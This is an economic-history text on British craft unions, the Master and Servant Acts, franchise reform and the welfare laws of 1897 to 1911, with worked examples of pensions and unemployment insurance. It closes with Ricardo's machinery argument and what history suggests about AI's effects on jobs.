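Skilled engineers had stronger unions than weavers, but machines threatened their position too. In the early workshops a millwright made a flat iron surface by chiselling the metal and then filing it smooth. From the 1830s employers bought planing machines, which moved the metal against a fixed or sliding cutter and did the job much more accurately. Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, said in 1856 that planing had cut the cost of a square foot of flat cast iron from 12 shillings to a penny.

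Employers could train labourers to mind these machines. A Salford machine-maker told Parliament in 1841 that the man on his planing machine earned 12 to 14 shillings a week. That was about a third of what a London millwright had earned for six days' work in 1813. James Nasmyth, another toolmaker, recalled that he had gone from employing one boy for every four mechanics to nearly four boys for every mechanic. Engineering was growing so fast that skilled men could usually still find work, but they were much more vulnerable after the railway boom of the 1840s ended.

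In 1851 several local societies merged to form the Amalgamated Society of Engineers (ASE). That December it told its members in London and Lancashire to refuse piecework and regular overtime from the new year. Employers often organised piecework through a piece master, who took a lump sum for a job and hired men to do it, so he gained by paying them as little as possible.

Overtime mattered because trade was slack. Ten men working 72 hours a week do as much as twelve working 60, so regular overtime can leave two men without a job. In 1851 the union spent £4,000 on members without work, yet at John Penn's works in Greenwich the engines ran all week and men often had to work on Sundays. For employers, a planing machine could cost £500 and earned nothing while idle.

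The employers responded by closing their works to the men from 10 January 1852. Burgess used a newspaper's list of firms, which showed that 36 Lancashire firms with 10,350 workers joined the lock-out, while 42 Manchester firms with only 2,100 workers did not. Order books from Nasmyth's factory show that the Lancashire firms in the lock-out had also bought most of the machine tools he sold in the county. Burgess concludes that machinery had made the skilled men more militant. The order books are good evidence that the dispute centred on mechanised firms, but large firms could also better afford a long closure and probably employed more union members. Size and machinery were too closely linked for the list to separate their effects.

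By April the engineers' union had nearly run out of money, and its members returned to work on the employers' terms. Many had to sign the document renouncing the union, but kept paying their subscriptions because they thought a forced promise did not bind them. Membership fell from about 12,000 to under 10,000 in 1852, then grew to more than 30,000 by the late 1860s.

For the next few decades the ASE avoided large strikes where it could. It built up its funds from a subscription of a shilling a week, paid benefits to members who were ill, old or out of work, and tried to limit the number of apprentices. But it never settled who should work the machines. In 1897 a dispute over shorter hours in London grew into a national lock-out, and the union lost again. The 1898 settlement let employers choose which workers to put on machines.

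### Whom the craft unions left out

The Amalgamated Society of Engineers (ASE) admitted only men who had learned the trade and could earn the usual skilled wage. It did not admit women until the Second World War. Its subscription of a shilling a week was about 8% of the pay of a machine-minder who earned 13 shillings, and few machine-minders could have afforded to join even if the union had let them.

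Craft unions raised pay partly by excluding other workers. A Manchester engineering employer told Parliament in 1824 that he had stopped taking millwright apprentices because his men said there were already enough. This protected the men's wages but left a weaver's son with fewer chances to become a millwright.

The Lancashire power-loom weavers' unions admitted women, who did much of the weaving. Farm labourers formed a national union in 1872. It had more than 80,000 members before farmers in the eastern counties locked many of them out in 1874. Less skilled workers did not organise on a large scale until 1888–89, when London matchwomen, gasworkers and dockers won well-known disputes.

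| Year | Union members | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1840s | About 100,000 | Under 2% |
| 1888 | About 750,000 | 5% |
| 1892 | 1.58 million | 11% |
| 1901 | 2.03 million | 13% |
| 1906 | 2.21 million | 13% |
| 1911 | 3.14 million | 18% |

Official counts begin in 1892, and the earlier numbers are historians' estimates.

### Prison for leaving a job

The Master and Servant Acts made it a crime for workers to leave a job early, whether or not they belonged to a union. The maximum penalty was three months in prison. In England and Wales, employers brought roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875. Christopher Frank, in a book on the campaign against these laws, describes how they helped employers to discipline workers and fight strikes. Unions, Chartists and a few radical solicitors opposed the laws from the 1840s.

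In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) asked whether employers mainly used these laws to stop workers from taking better jobs. If so, prosecutions should have risen when labour was scarce. Suppose a collier agrees to work for a year at 24 shillings a week. If the price of coal then rises sharply and a nearby pit offers 30 shillings, he has a reason to leave, and his employer has a reason to prosecute him.

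The study used yearly counts of prosecutions in each district and compared districts that had textile, iron or coal industries with those that did not. Naidu and Yuchtman measured the demand for labour by changes in market prices, such as the price of cotton cloth relative to raw cotton. A single district could hardly control these prices, so they are less likely to reflect a local quarrel or a strict magistrate. Prosecutions rose in textile, iron and coal districts alike when the local industry did well.

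Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original results and then tested them with other methods. The results held in half of their checks. They were weaker when the team compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, which matters because a boom might bring more people, more police and more court cases of every kind. They were also weaker when the team allowed each region to have its own good and bad years. That is a demanding test because cotton and coal were regionally concentrated, so it removes much of the variation in demand along with other regional changes. The link between booms and prosecutions is still plausible, but less certain than it first appeared.

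Parliament abolished prison for ordinary breaches of contract in 1875. Naidu and Yuchtman found that wages then rose more in counties that had had more prosecutions. They also found that wages responded more strongly to changes in the demand for labour. They argue that the old law had kept wages lower but steadier. For example, an employer who knew that his collier could not leave in a boom could afford to keep paying him 24 shillings in a slump, when other pits paid 20. After 1875 the collier could leave for a pit that paid 30 shillings in a boom, but he had less protection when trade was bad.

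This result suggests that the law had kept some workers' pay below what other employers would have offered. But the counties with many prosecutions also had a lot of industry, and their wages may have risen faster for other reasons. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the new law.

### New voters and new union laws

The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to most male householders in the boroughs and nearly doubled the United Kingdom's electorate, from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million. The Act of 1884 extended similar rights to the counties, where many miners and farm labourers lived, and the electorate grew to about 5.7 million. Around 40% of men still had no vote, including many lodgers, servants and men on poor relief. No women could vote in parliamentary elections.

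Unions had reason to want supporters in Parliament in 1867. That year the courts ruled that a union could not use a law protecting the funds of friendly societies to recover money from a dishonest official, because the union's rules restrained trade. The Trade Union Act of 1871 declared that a union was not unlawful merely because it restrained trade, so unions could now register and protect their money in court. But on the same day Parliament passed another Act with strict penalties for picketing, in which strikers stand outside a workplace to persuade others not to go in. An Act of 1859 had allowed peaceful persuasion, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

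The Trades Union Congress, founded in 1868, campaigned against the picketing law and urged members to question candidates about it. In the 1874 election, voters removed the Liberal government and chose two miners as MPs. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government then passed two laws in 1875. The Employers and Workmen Act made breach of contract a civil matter for workers too, with a few exceptions such as gas and water workers, whose sudden departure could cut off a town's supply.

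Under the Conspiracy and Protection of Property Act, workers who went on strike or otherwise acted together in a dispute could no longer be charged with criminal conspiracy unless what they did would have been a crime if one person had done it. Intimidation remained an offence (Irish Statute Book), but Batt considers that this Act and the 1906 Act in effect legalised peaceful picketing.

In 1900 railwaymen struck against the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales, and the company sued their union. The House of Lords ruled in 1901 that a union could be liable for what its officials did during a strike, so even a successful strike could bankrupt a union. The railwaymen's union paid £23,000 in damages.

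The ruling persuaded many unions to support the Labour Representation Committee, a new body for electing working-class MPs. Its affiliated membership more than doubled between 1901 and 1903. In 1906 the committee won 29 seats and became the Labour Party. The new Liberal government passed the Trade Disputes Act the same year. The Act protected unions from being sued for damages over a strike and confirmed the right to picket peacefully.

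### Why did Parliament extend the vote?

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the men who already had power voted to share it because they feared revolution. A government can promise help to the poor while crowds are in the streets, then break the promise once they go home. Giving poorer people the vote makes the promise more believable because they can then defend their gains at elections.

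Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that many existing voters wanted reform for their own benefit. For example, a town of 1,000 people might have 100 voters and £1,000 to spend on either payments to voters or a sewer worth £12 to each resident. A party could win by promising £19 each to 52 voters and nothing to the other 48, an average of about £10 per voter. If everyone could vote, dividing the money among a majority would give each person only about £2, so the party that promised the sewer would win. A voter who did not know whether he would be among the 52 would therefore do better on average under the wider franchise, because the sewer would be worth £12 to him.

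Fear of revolution explains the reform of 1832 fairly well, although the Swing riots probably won the Whigs only some of their seats in 1831. It is harder to reconcile with Chartism, the largest movement of the century. Parliament rejected the Chartists' demands in 1848, then extended the vote in 1867 after much smaller disturbances, such as the crowds that pulled down the railings of Hyde Park in 1866. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that the government was strong enough to resist in 1848 and less sure of itself later. That answer is difficult to test without a separate measure of how strong the government felt.

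The public-spending explanation fits the Reform Act of 1867 better, since Acts on schools in 1870 and public health in 1875 followed within a decade. But small ratepayers in the towns had often resisted paying for sewers, so a wider franchise did not always produce more spending. Party rivalry also mattered. Disraeli, who led a minority in the Commons in 1867, accepted a much wider franchise than he had first proposed, partly to deny the Liberals a victory.

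Neither theory fits every reform, but what workers did with their votes gives some support to Acemoglu and Robinson. The laws of 1875 and 1906 shifted power from employers to workers, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect a wider franchise to protect lasting gains of that kind. This is better evidence of the vote's effects than of why MPs granted it.

### Did unions raise wages?

Unions could raise their own members' pay, especially where they controlled who entered a trade. But they are a poor explanation for the general rise in real wages, which began around 1840, when fewer than one worker in fifty belonged to a union. By 1888, after wages had risen for almost half a century, only about one in twenty did. Some employers may have matched union rates to keep unions out, but this could hardly have affected farm labourers or servants in places without a union.

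Union growth and real wage growth do not match after 1900 either. Membership rose by more than half between 1901 and 1911, but real wages barely grew because prices rose about as fast as pay. This does not prove that unions had no effect, since they may have prevented a fall in real wages, and workers may have joined because prices were rising. Rising productivity and cheaper food are much more likely than unions to explain the growth in real wages in the decades before 1888. The end of prison for breach of contract may also have helped, and it benefited workers both inside and outside unions.

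## Pensions, minimum wages and unemployment insurance, 1886–1911

Many craft unions paid benefit to members who were out of work, so they kept count of them. The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, collected these counts and published the percentage of members without jobs, which was the closest thing Britain had to an unemployment rate. It was about 10% in 1886, 2% in 1890, 7.5% in 1893 and nearly 8% in 1908. Changes in how willing engineers and shipbuilders were to work could hardly explain such large swings, although the Poor Law of 1834 had assumed that an able-bodied man without work was probably avoiding it.

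The figures covered mostly skilled men. *Transforming the unemployed* describes how unions used benefit payments to control the labour market as well as to support members. A man with 10 shillings a week from his union could afford to refuse a job that paid below the union rate.

Boyer (2018), in *Unemployment and Unemployment Relief*, shows that the published unemployment rates greatly understate a manual worker's chance of losing his job. For example, if the rate averages 5% over a year, workers spend an average of 2.6 weeks unemployed. If each spell lasts ten weeks and nobody has two, 26 in every 100 workers lose their jobs during the year.

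*Constructing unemployment* rejects the idea that better statistics could reveal a "real" unemployment rate. A docker who got three days' work a week might count as employed, unemployed or half of each, depending on who was counting and why. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing 1908 with today, but the swings in the union figures are too large to come from definitions alone.

### From relief works to Beveridge

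Outdoor relief had been cut in the 1870s, so when the economy slumped in the mid-1880s, many able-bodied men could get relief only in the workhouse. In February 1886 a meeting of unemployed men in London ended in a riot in the West End. The next month Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for poor relief, sent local authorities a circular urging them to offer paid work in bad times. The work was to be something anyone could do, without competing with existing jobs or carrying the stigma of pauperism. Chamberlain had in effect accepted that respectable men could be out of work through no fault of their own.

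Social surveys supported him. Charles Booth, a shipowner, began a study of London in 1886 and found 30.7% of its people in poverty. He examined the causes of poverty in about 4,000 poor East End households. Low pay and casual or irregular work accounted for the poverty of 55% of the poorest households and 68% of the rest, while drink and thriftlessness accounted for only about one in seven. Booth relied heavily on the impressions of school attendance officers, so these percentages are rough.

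Seebohm Rowntree, of the chocolate-making family, surveyed York in 1899. He calculated that a couple with three children needed at least 21*s.* 8*d.* a week. About 10% of the city's people lived in families that could not afford his minimum however carefully they spent. Low wages were the main cause for about half of them and large families for more than a fifth. Unemployment and irregular work accounted for only 5%, though trade was good that year.

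The Unemployed Workmen Act of 1905 created distress committees in London and the larger towns. They could provide temporary work or help men to emigrate, but at first they had to pay the men's wages out of charitable donations. Boyer judges that neither these committees nor the earlier municipal works dealt well with unemployment. Many applicants were casual labourers who were short of work every year, and a few weeks of digging did not give them steadier employment.

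William Beveridge, a journalist who became a civil servant, stated the new view in the title of his 1909 book, *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry*. He blamed fluctuations in trade, the decline of particular industries, and employers' practice of keeping more casual workers at hand than they needed. For example, if ten wharves together need 400 men on an average day, but each may need 60 on its busiest day, then 60 men wait at each gate. The 600 men share 400 jobs and average four days' work out of six.

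Beveridge wanted labour exchanges where the wharves could hire from a single pool. About 400 men could then have steady work, but the other 200 would have no dock work. He expected them to find other jobs, and wanted insurance to support regular workers between jobs.

### What the new laws provided

| Law | Whom it covered | What it provided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 | Workers in factories, mines, quarries, railways, engineering and some building | Half pay after an accident, up to £1 a week | Employers |
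| Old Age Pensions Act 1908 | People aged 70 and over with low incomes | Up to 5*s.* a week | Taxpayers |
| Trade Boards Act 1909 | Four low-paid trades | A legal minimum wage | Employers |
| Labour Exchanges Act 1909 | Anyone seeking work | Free help in finding a job | Taxpayers |
| National Insurance Act 1911, Part I | Most employed people aged 16 and over | Sick pay and a doctor | Workers, employers and taxpayers |
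| National Insurance Act 1911, Part II | Seven trades | 7*s.* a week when out of work | Workers, employers and taxpayers |

Before 1897 an injured worker usually had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Under the Workmen's Compensation Act of that year, the employer had to pay even if nobody was to blame, unless the worker had caused the accident by serious and wilful misconduct. Payments began in the third week. If the worker died, his dependants received three years' wages, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300. In 1906 Parliament extended the law to most other jobs and to some industrial diseases.

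Pensions took much longer to arrive. Thane (2008), in *Old Age Pensions Act 1908*, traces the debate back to 1878, when a clergyman, William Blackley, first put them on the political agenda. A contributory scheme would have been cheaper for the state but would have done little for women who had never earned enough to contribute. The Act of 1908 therefore paid pensions out of taxes. Anyone with an income of up to £21 a year received the full 5 shillings a week. The pension then fell in steps, and stopped at incomes above £31 10*s.*

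Applicants also had to pass a character test, and until the end of 1910 the Act excluded most people who had recently received poor relief. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Old-Age Pensions Act*, around 500,000 people were eligible, and the government kept the pension low so that workers would still save for old age. A person living alone needed about 7 shillings a week by Rowntree's standard.

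The Trade Boards Act created boards of the kind that handloom weavers had asked for in 1835, though only in tailoring, paper-box making, lace finishing and chainmaking. These trades employed about 200,000 people, mostly women. Each board had equal numbers of employers and workers, plus independent members who could settle disagreements. The chainmaking board set a minimum of 2½*d.* an hour for women, about 11 shillings for a 54-hour week, which roughly doubled what many of them earned. Some employers at Cradley Heath, near Birmingham, tried to get women to sign away their right to this rate for six months, but the women held out for ten weeks in 1910 and won.

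The first state labour exchanges opened in February 1910. Employers did not have to use them. Many trade unionists feared that the exchanges would supply strike-breakers, so the government let workers refuse a vacancy caused by a strike, or one that paid less than the usual rate, without losing their place on the register.

Part I of the *National Insurance Act 1911* took 4*d.* a week from a man's wages and 3*d.* from his employer. This 7*d.* covered seven-ninths of the cost of benefits and the state paid the rest, so David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, could promise workers "ninepence for fourpence". The lowest-paid adults contributed nothing. From the fourth day of an illness, a man received 10 shillings a week and a woman 7*s.* 6*d.*, for up to 26 weeks. If the illness continued, both could get 5 shillings a week once they had contributed for two years. Members could also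 see a doctor free of charge.

The US Bureau of Labor's *British National Insurance Act, 1911* (1912) reports an estimate of 14 million people in the compulsory scheme. About ten million of them registered with friendly societies, unions and other approved bodies within three days of the scheme's start in July 1912. The scheme offered an insured man's family almost nothing apart from a payment of 30 shillings when his wife gave birth. It also left out wives who did paid work at home, unless they lived mainly on their own earnings.

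### An engineer out of work for ten weeks

Part II covered building, construction works, shipbuilding, mechanical engineering, ironfounding, vehicle-making and some sawmilling. About 2¼ million people, roughly 13% of the workforce, worked in these trades, and nearly all were men. Workers and employers each paid 2½*d.* a week, and the state added a third of their combined contributions.

Suppose a fitter who earns 36 shillings a week has paid 45 contributions when he loses his job.

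| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| His contributions | 45 × 2½*d.* | 9*s.* 4½*d.* |
| His employer's contributions | 45 × 2½*d.* | 9*s.* 4½*d.* |
| The state's contribution | One-third of 18*s.* 9*d.* | 6*s.* 3*d.* |
| Benefit he has earned | 45 ÷ 5 | 9 weeks |
| Benefit for ten weeks out of work | 9 × 7*s.* | £3 3*s.* |
| Normal pay for ten weeks | 10 × 36*s.* | £18 |

He receives nothing for the first week, then 7 shillings a week for nine weeks. The benefit replaces 17.5% of his lost pay. Each weekly payment is just under a third of Rowntree's weekly minimum for a family with three children.

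He has now used up the benefit he earned. If he had worked in the trade for 15 months before the Act began, he would have up to 25 extra contributions to his credit, enough for another five weeks. The Act limited benefit to 15 weeks a year. A union man would do better. If his union paid him 10 shillings a week for all ten weeks, he would receive £5, or 28% of his normal pay, and the union could reclaim £3 3*s.* from the state fund.

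The fund had received only 25 shillings on the fitter's account, so it depended on other men staying in work. It could spend up to a tenth of its income on administration, which left 6*d.* from each week a man worked. It needed 14 weeks of contributions to pay for one week of benefit, so it could break even only if insured men drew benefit for no more than about one week in fifteen. That was feasible in ordinary slumps, but the fund could not have supported men whose trade had disappeared permanently.

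The old suspicion of the unemployed also persisted. A leaflet on the bill, *National Insurance Against Sickness and Unemployment*, assured readers that limiting benefit to one week for every five contributions would automatically rid the scheme of "loafers". The Act also stopped benefit for six weeks if a man left his job without good reason or lost it through misconduct. Strikers received nothing while the stoppage lasted. But an unemployed man could refuse a job in his own district that paid less than he usually earned there, which gave all insured workers a protection previously limited to union members.

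Whiteside (2015) explains in *Who were the Unemployed* that officials now needed one legal definition of unemployment for all seven trades. Unions had been able to make their own rules. Under the state scheme, a man who had used up his 15 weeks stopped receiving benefit whether or not he had found work.

### Old people on poor relief before and after 1908

In 1908 about 957,000 people in England and Wales were 70 or older, and on an average day some 236,000 of them, almost a quarter, received poor relief. John Burns, the minister responsible, gave the estimates behind these totals in Hansard (1908) and warned that the relief figures were rough. *Poverty among the elderly in late Victorian England* (Boyer and Schmidle, 2009) finds that poverty among the old remained high even though manual workers' pay had risen quickly.

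A 1913 parliamentary paper, which The Spectator (1913) summarised, tracks the number of people over 70 on relief in England and Wales.

| Date | In workhouses and other institutions | Outdoor relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1906 | 61,378 | 168,096 | 229,474 |
| January 1910 | 57,701 | 138,223 | 195,924 |
| January 1911 | 55,261 | 93,177 | 148,438 |
| January 1912 | 49,370 | 9,530 | 58,900 |
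| January 1913 | 49,207 | 8,563 | 57,770 |

Outdoor relief for the old almost vanished, but mainly after January 1911, when the state began to grant pensions to people who had been on relief. Burns linked the drop to this change (Hansard, 1911). Most of these people had moved from one public payment to another, so the table does not show that 170,000 old people escaped poverty. They still gained, because 5 shillings a week was usually more than the parish had given them and they no longer had to ask the guardians for it. The number of old people in workhouses fell much less. Many people there were frail or had nowhere else to live, and the pension was too small to pay for a nurse.

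Pensions also let some people stop work. Giesecke and Jaeger, in *Pension Incentives and Labor Supply*, use the full 1911 census and find that the share of people in the labour force, meaning those working or looking for work, dropped abruptly by 6 percentage points at age 70. This was a fall of 13%, so about 46% of the group they studied would have been in the labour force without the pension. At five shillings a week, it was too little for most of them to retire on.

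In *Can Pensions Save Lives*, Schacht-Picozzi and Jäger (2026) compare changes in death rates above and below the pension age and find that deaths among the old declined after pension payments began in 1909. The decline was larger in counties with more pensioners, and deaths from both infectious and other diseases fell. Census records suggest that deaths fell because old people lived in less crowded homes and some retired from occupations with high death rates.

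Overstated ages make any such comparison difficult. Many people of 70 had no birth certificate. If people of 68 told both the pension officer and the census that they were 70, the over-70s would look healthier than before, especially where many people claimed pensions. The evidence on crowding and retirement makes a real effect more likely, but its size is less certain.

Health insurance is harder to assess because war broke out two years after the British scheme began, but Germany's scheme ran for much longer in peacetime. *Bismarck's health insurance and its impact on mortality* (VoxEU) compares German blue-collar workers, who had to join from 1884, with public servants, whose death rates had previously followed the same trend. By the end of the century the scheme had reduced blue-collar deaths by almost 9%. Much of the reduction was among workers' children, perhaps because sick pay kept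 the family fed. The British scheme may therefore also have helped children it did not insure.

Minimum wages do not seem to have destroyed many jobs. The historian R. H. Tawney studied chainmaking in 1914 and found little sign of job losses, although trade was booming and a slump would have been a harder test. The boom also kept claims on the unemployment fund low before the war.

### Why Parliament acted

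In *The Winding Road to the Welfare State* (2019), Boyer gives much of the credit for the reforms to workers' growing political voice and greater public awareness of their insecurity. Espuelas, in *George R. Boyer, The winding road to the welfare state*, notes that the book draws on years of Boyer's research into poor relief, unemployment and poverty. Insecurity was widespread, but it cannot be the whole explanation. McLennan (2021), in *Labour's Right to Work Bill and the Politics of Unemployment Reform 1907-1911*, discusses the objection that other European countries had similar levels of unemployment and poverty but responded differently.

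Working men's votes helped bring about pensions, though not quickly or directly. Most male householders could vote by 1884, but pensions came only in 1908, and they most helped old women and paupers, who could not vote. Younger voters, however, had parents to support and expected to grow old themselves. In July 1907 the Liberals lost two by-elections, one to Labour and one to an independent socialist. These defeats probably made the government move faster, but H. H. Asquith, then chancellor, had already promised in his April budget to start on pensions.

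Labour's plan for the unemployed was more ambitious than the government's. Its Right to Work Bill of 1907 would have made local authorities find work for an unemployed person or support him. The Commons rejected it by a large majority in 1908. McLennan argues that dealing with the Liberal reforms helped turn Labour from a party of idealists into one that settled for what was possible. The unions had more influence on the details of the government's plan, such as the right to refuse strike-breaking work and the refunds for unions that paid benefit.

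Fear about the nation's fitness grew during the Boer War of 1899–1902, when the army rejected many volunteers as unfit. This fear helps explain free school meals in 1906 and perhaps health insurance, but not pensions for people of 70.

The German example also explains only part of the programme. Germany had introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old age insurance in 1889, and Lloyd George went to study its system in August 1908, after Parliament had passed the pensions law. According to Thane, Bismarck's pensions were meant for industrial workers, who paid contributions, whereas the British pension was meant for the very old and very poor. Lloyd George did borrow compulsory contributions for sickness insurance. But Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927, so Part II could not have been a copy.

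Local ratepayers had a good financial reason to prefer pensions to more generous poor relief. Pensions in England and Wales cost nearly £8 million in 1911–12, as much as a local tax of 9*d.* in the pound would have raised. National taxpayers now paid this money, and the parishes had far fewer old people to support, but the country as a whole did not save money.

### How much did machines matter?

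Workmen's compensation had the clearest connection with machinery, but it dealt with injury, not displacement. The unemployment scheme covered trades where work rose and fell with the seasons or the trade cycle. It left out cotton and bootmaking, two of the industries that machines had changed most. Cotton mills usually responded to a slump by putting everyone on short time, which the scheme was not designed to cover.

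Machines had expanded lace finishing and created its badly paid work. Factories in Nottingham made the lace by machine, then sent it out to women who separated and finished it by hand at home. These women had little bargaining power, so a minimum wage was a sensible remedy.

Displacement may partly explain the introduction of pensions, because a worker who lost a trade at 60 had little chance of learning another. But illness, low lifetime pay and widowhood would have left many people poor in old age even without any change in technology.

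The 1911 Act contained one measure that could help a displaced worker retrain. If a man in one of the seven insured trades repeatedly failed to get or keep a job because he lacked skill, an insurance officer could use the fund to pay for technical instruction. The officer had to believe that this would reduce the man's future claims. A handloom weaver of the 1820s would not have qualified even if the Act had covered weaving, because he still had work. His problem was the falling piece rate, so a trade board would have helped him more than insurance.

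## What economists infer about machines and labour, from Ricardo to AI

In 1819 David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of his day, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He had changed his mind by 1821, when he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he wrote that workers' belief that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Economists still disagree about which of his two opinions the Industrial Revolution supports, and many now look to that history for clues about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect workers.

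Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the handloom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected much the same argument when the writer John Barton put it to him in 1817. In 1819, during large protests by weavers, he joined a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws. But nobody has found a statement from Ricardo that confirms the link. The weavers would also have been an imperfect example, because power looms did only about a tenth of the weaving in 1820, though his argument does not depend on them.

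### Ricardo's example

Ricardo imagined a capitalist who grows food and makes other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit, 10% of his capital, and puts the other £13,000 towards the next year's wages.

In Ricardo's example, an employer has half his workers spend a year building a machine. He still pays everyone, but the other half can produce only £7,500 worth of necessities.

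| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of the new machine | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

At £26 a year each, £13,000 pays 500 workers and £5,500 pays about 210. The capitalist still makes £2,000 a year, and his capital is still worth £20,000, though more of it is now in machinery. He therefore has no financial reason to care that about 290 people have lost their jobs.

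In this example output falls by half, but Ricardo saw that workers could lose even when output rises. He described a farmer with a hundred men who finds that the food he gives fifty of them could instead feed horses that do more work. The farm then produces more than before, and fifty men have to look for other work.

Ricardo assumed a sudden invention to keep his example simple. He expected that in practice machines would arrive gradually and employers would pay for them mostly out of new savings. A machine bought this way takes nothing from existing wages, but the demand for labour then grows more slowly than the country's capital. He also opposed any attempt to discourage machines, because owners might take their capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers.

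### The compensation argument

The standard reply to Ricardo, which economists call the compensation argument, is that the savings from a machine eventually pay for other jobs. Buyers who spend less on one product have more to spend on others, and owners who earn more can invest more.

Ricardo had once argued that workers displaced by machines would find other work. If knitters could make four times as many stockings with the same labour, but customers wanted only twice as many, half the knitters would have to leave the trade. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to make something else. People can eat only so much, but their desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts has no obvious limit. After 1821 Ricardo still expected higher savings to restore the demand for labour in time, but he no longer assumed that the money for wages would stay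 intact in the meantime.

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces how later economists became more confident about machines' effect on workers. In 1848 John Stuart Mill doubted that improvements often harmed "the labouring classes in the aggregate", even temporarily. This could be true even if a particular trade collapsed, since clerks' gains could offset weavers' losses. In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted that great inventions had at first reduced some workers to beggary, but expected wages to rise as capital accumulated.

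The cotton industry shows that compensation can work well and then fade. An industry adds jobs only when its output grows faster than its output per worker. Crafts, in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, gives these yearly growth rates for cotton.

| Period | Output | Output per worker | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 1800–1830 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
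| 1830–1860 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Employment in cotton rose from 34,000 people in 1761 to 427,000 in 1831 because cheaper cloth found many new buyers at home and abroad. After that, output kept growing at almost the same rate, but better machines could supply nearly all of the increase, and the industry employed only 446,000 people in 1861. These figures leave out most of the 700,000 hand spinners of 1770, because they worked in wool and flax.

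### Average and marginal productivity

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that compensation can fail because a machine may raise average productivity (output per worker) while lowering marginal productivity (the output one more worker would add). Employers care about marginal productivity when they decide whether to hire.

Suppose ten croppers each finish ten pieces of cloth a week by hand, and the owner of the workshop receives 2 shillings a piece. An eleventh man would bring in about 20 shillings a week, so the owner profits from hiring him at any wage below that. The owner then buys machines with which four workers can finish 120 pieces a week. Output per worker has tripled, from 10 pieces to 30. But the machines now do most of the work, and a fifth worker would add only 3 pieces, worth 6 shillings, so the owner will not hire one if the usual wage is 15 shillings.

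Cheaper finishing may still create jobs in the rest of the industry. Suppose the cloth trade employs 1,000 people, 100 of them finishers. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone earns the same, labour is the only cost and the machine is free. If the machine halves the labour needed for finishing, the price of cloth falls by 5%. The number of jobs then depends on how much more cloth people buy.

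| | Before | Sales rise by 2% | Sales rise by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers | 100 | 51 | 55 |
| Other cloth workers | 900 | 918 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 969 | 1,045 |

Total employment grows only if sales rise by more than about 5.3%. Even if sales rise by 10%, 45 finishers lose their jobs, and the 90 new jobs are in spinning and weaving. A finisher who cannot learn those trades or lives too far away does not benefit from the new jobs.

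When cloth gets cheaper, people can spend what they save on other goods, which can also create jobs in other industries. But Acemoglu and Johnson put more emphasis on new tasks, kinds of work that did not exist before. Railways needed signalmen, for example, and larger firms needed clerks and people to design and repair machines. New tasks raise the amount an additional worker can add to output. Acemoglu and Johnson think such work became widespread only after about 1850, which would help explain why wages took so long to rise.

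They add that workers without bargaining power may get little of the gain. But a lack of power does not explain the timing of wage growth very well, because real wages began to rise well before unions were common or most working men could vote.

The labour share is also a problem for the theory. Acemoglu and Johnson expect automation to reduce it, but in the best national accounts it held roughly steady between 1780 and 1860. Machines had reached only a few industries, which could explain the steady share. But that would also make the national figures for this period a weak test of the theory, so most of the support for it has to come from particular trades.

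### Four lessons for AI

Mokyr and his co-authors doubt that machines caused large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. Early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries that economists of the time had not foreseen, so a handloom weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

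Economists also point out that people have often predicted the end of work too soon. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2% of its labour force. The thirty years ended in 2025, and the prediction was badly wrong.

Yet Mokyr and his co-authors are less optimistic than sometimes portrayed. They accept that, on many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. They also thought it "frighteningly plausible" that machines able to read, reason and make decisions would disrupt much more of the labour market than earlier ones. AI systems can now do all three to some degree, so that warning matters more than it did in 2015.

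Their view of the Industrial Revolution itself looks weaker now. They wrote before Caprettini and Voth linked threshing machines to the Swing riots, and before Schneider measured the loss of women's work across the country. Their main examples of ruined cottage workers are weavers and knitters, who were far fewer than spinners.

Schneider thinks economists overlooked the spinners because most were women, whose work left fewer records, and because no unemployment statistics existed. He calls them a cautionary tale but also an atypical case, since few inventions have displaced so many people or raised output per worker so much. He and his colleague Jonathan Jayes have found other technologies that destroyed many jobs, in some cases leading to long-term unemployment. The spinners' case shows that a new technology can displace people on a huge scale, but it is little help in judging how likely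 AI is to do so.

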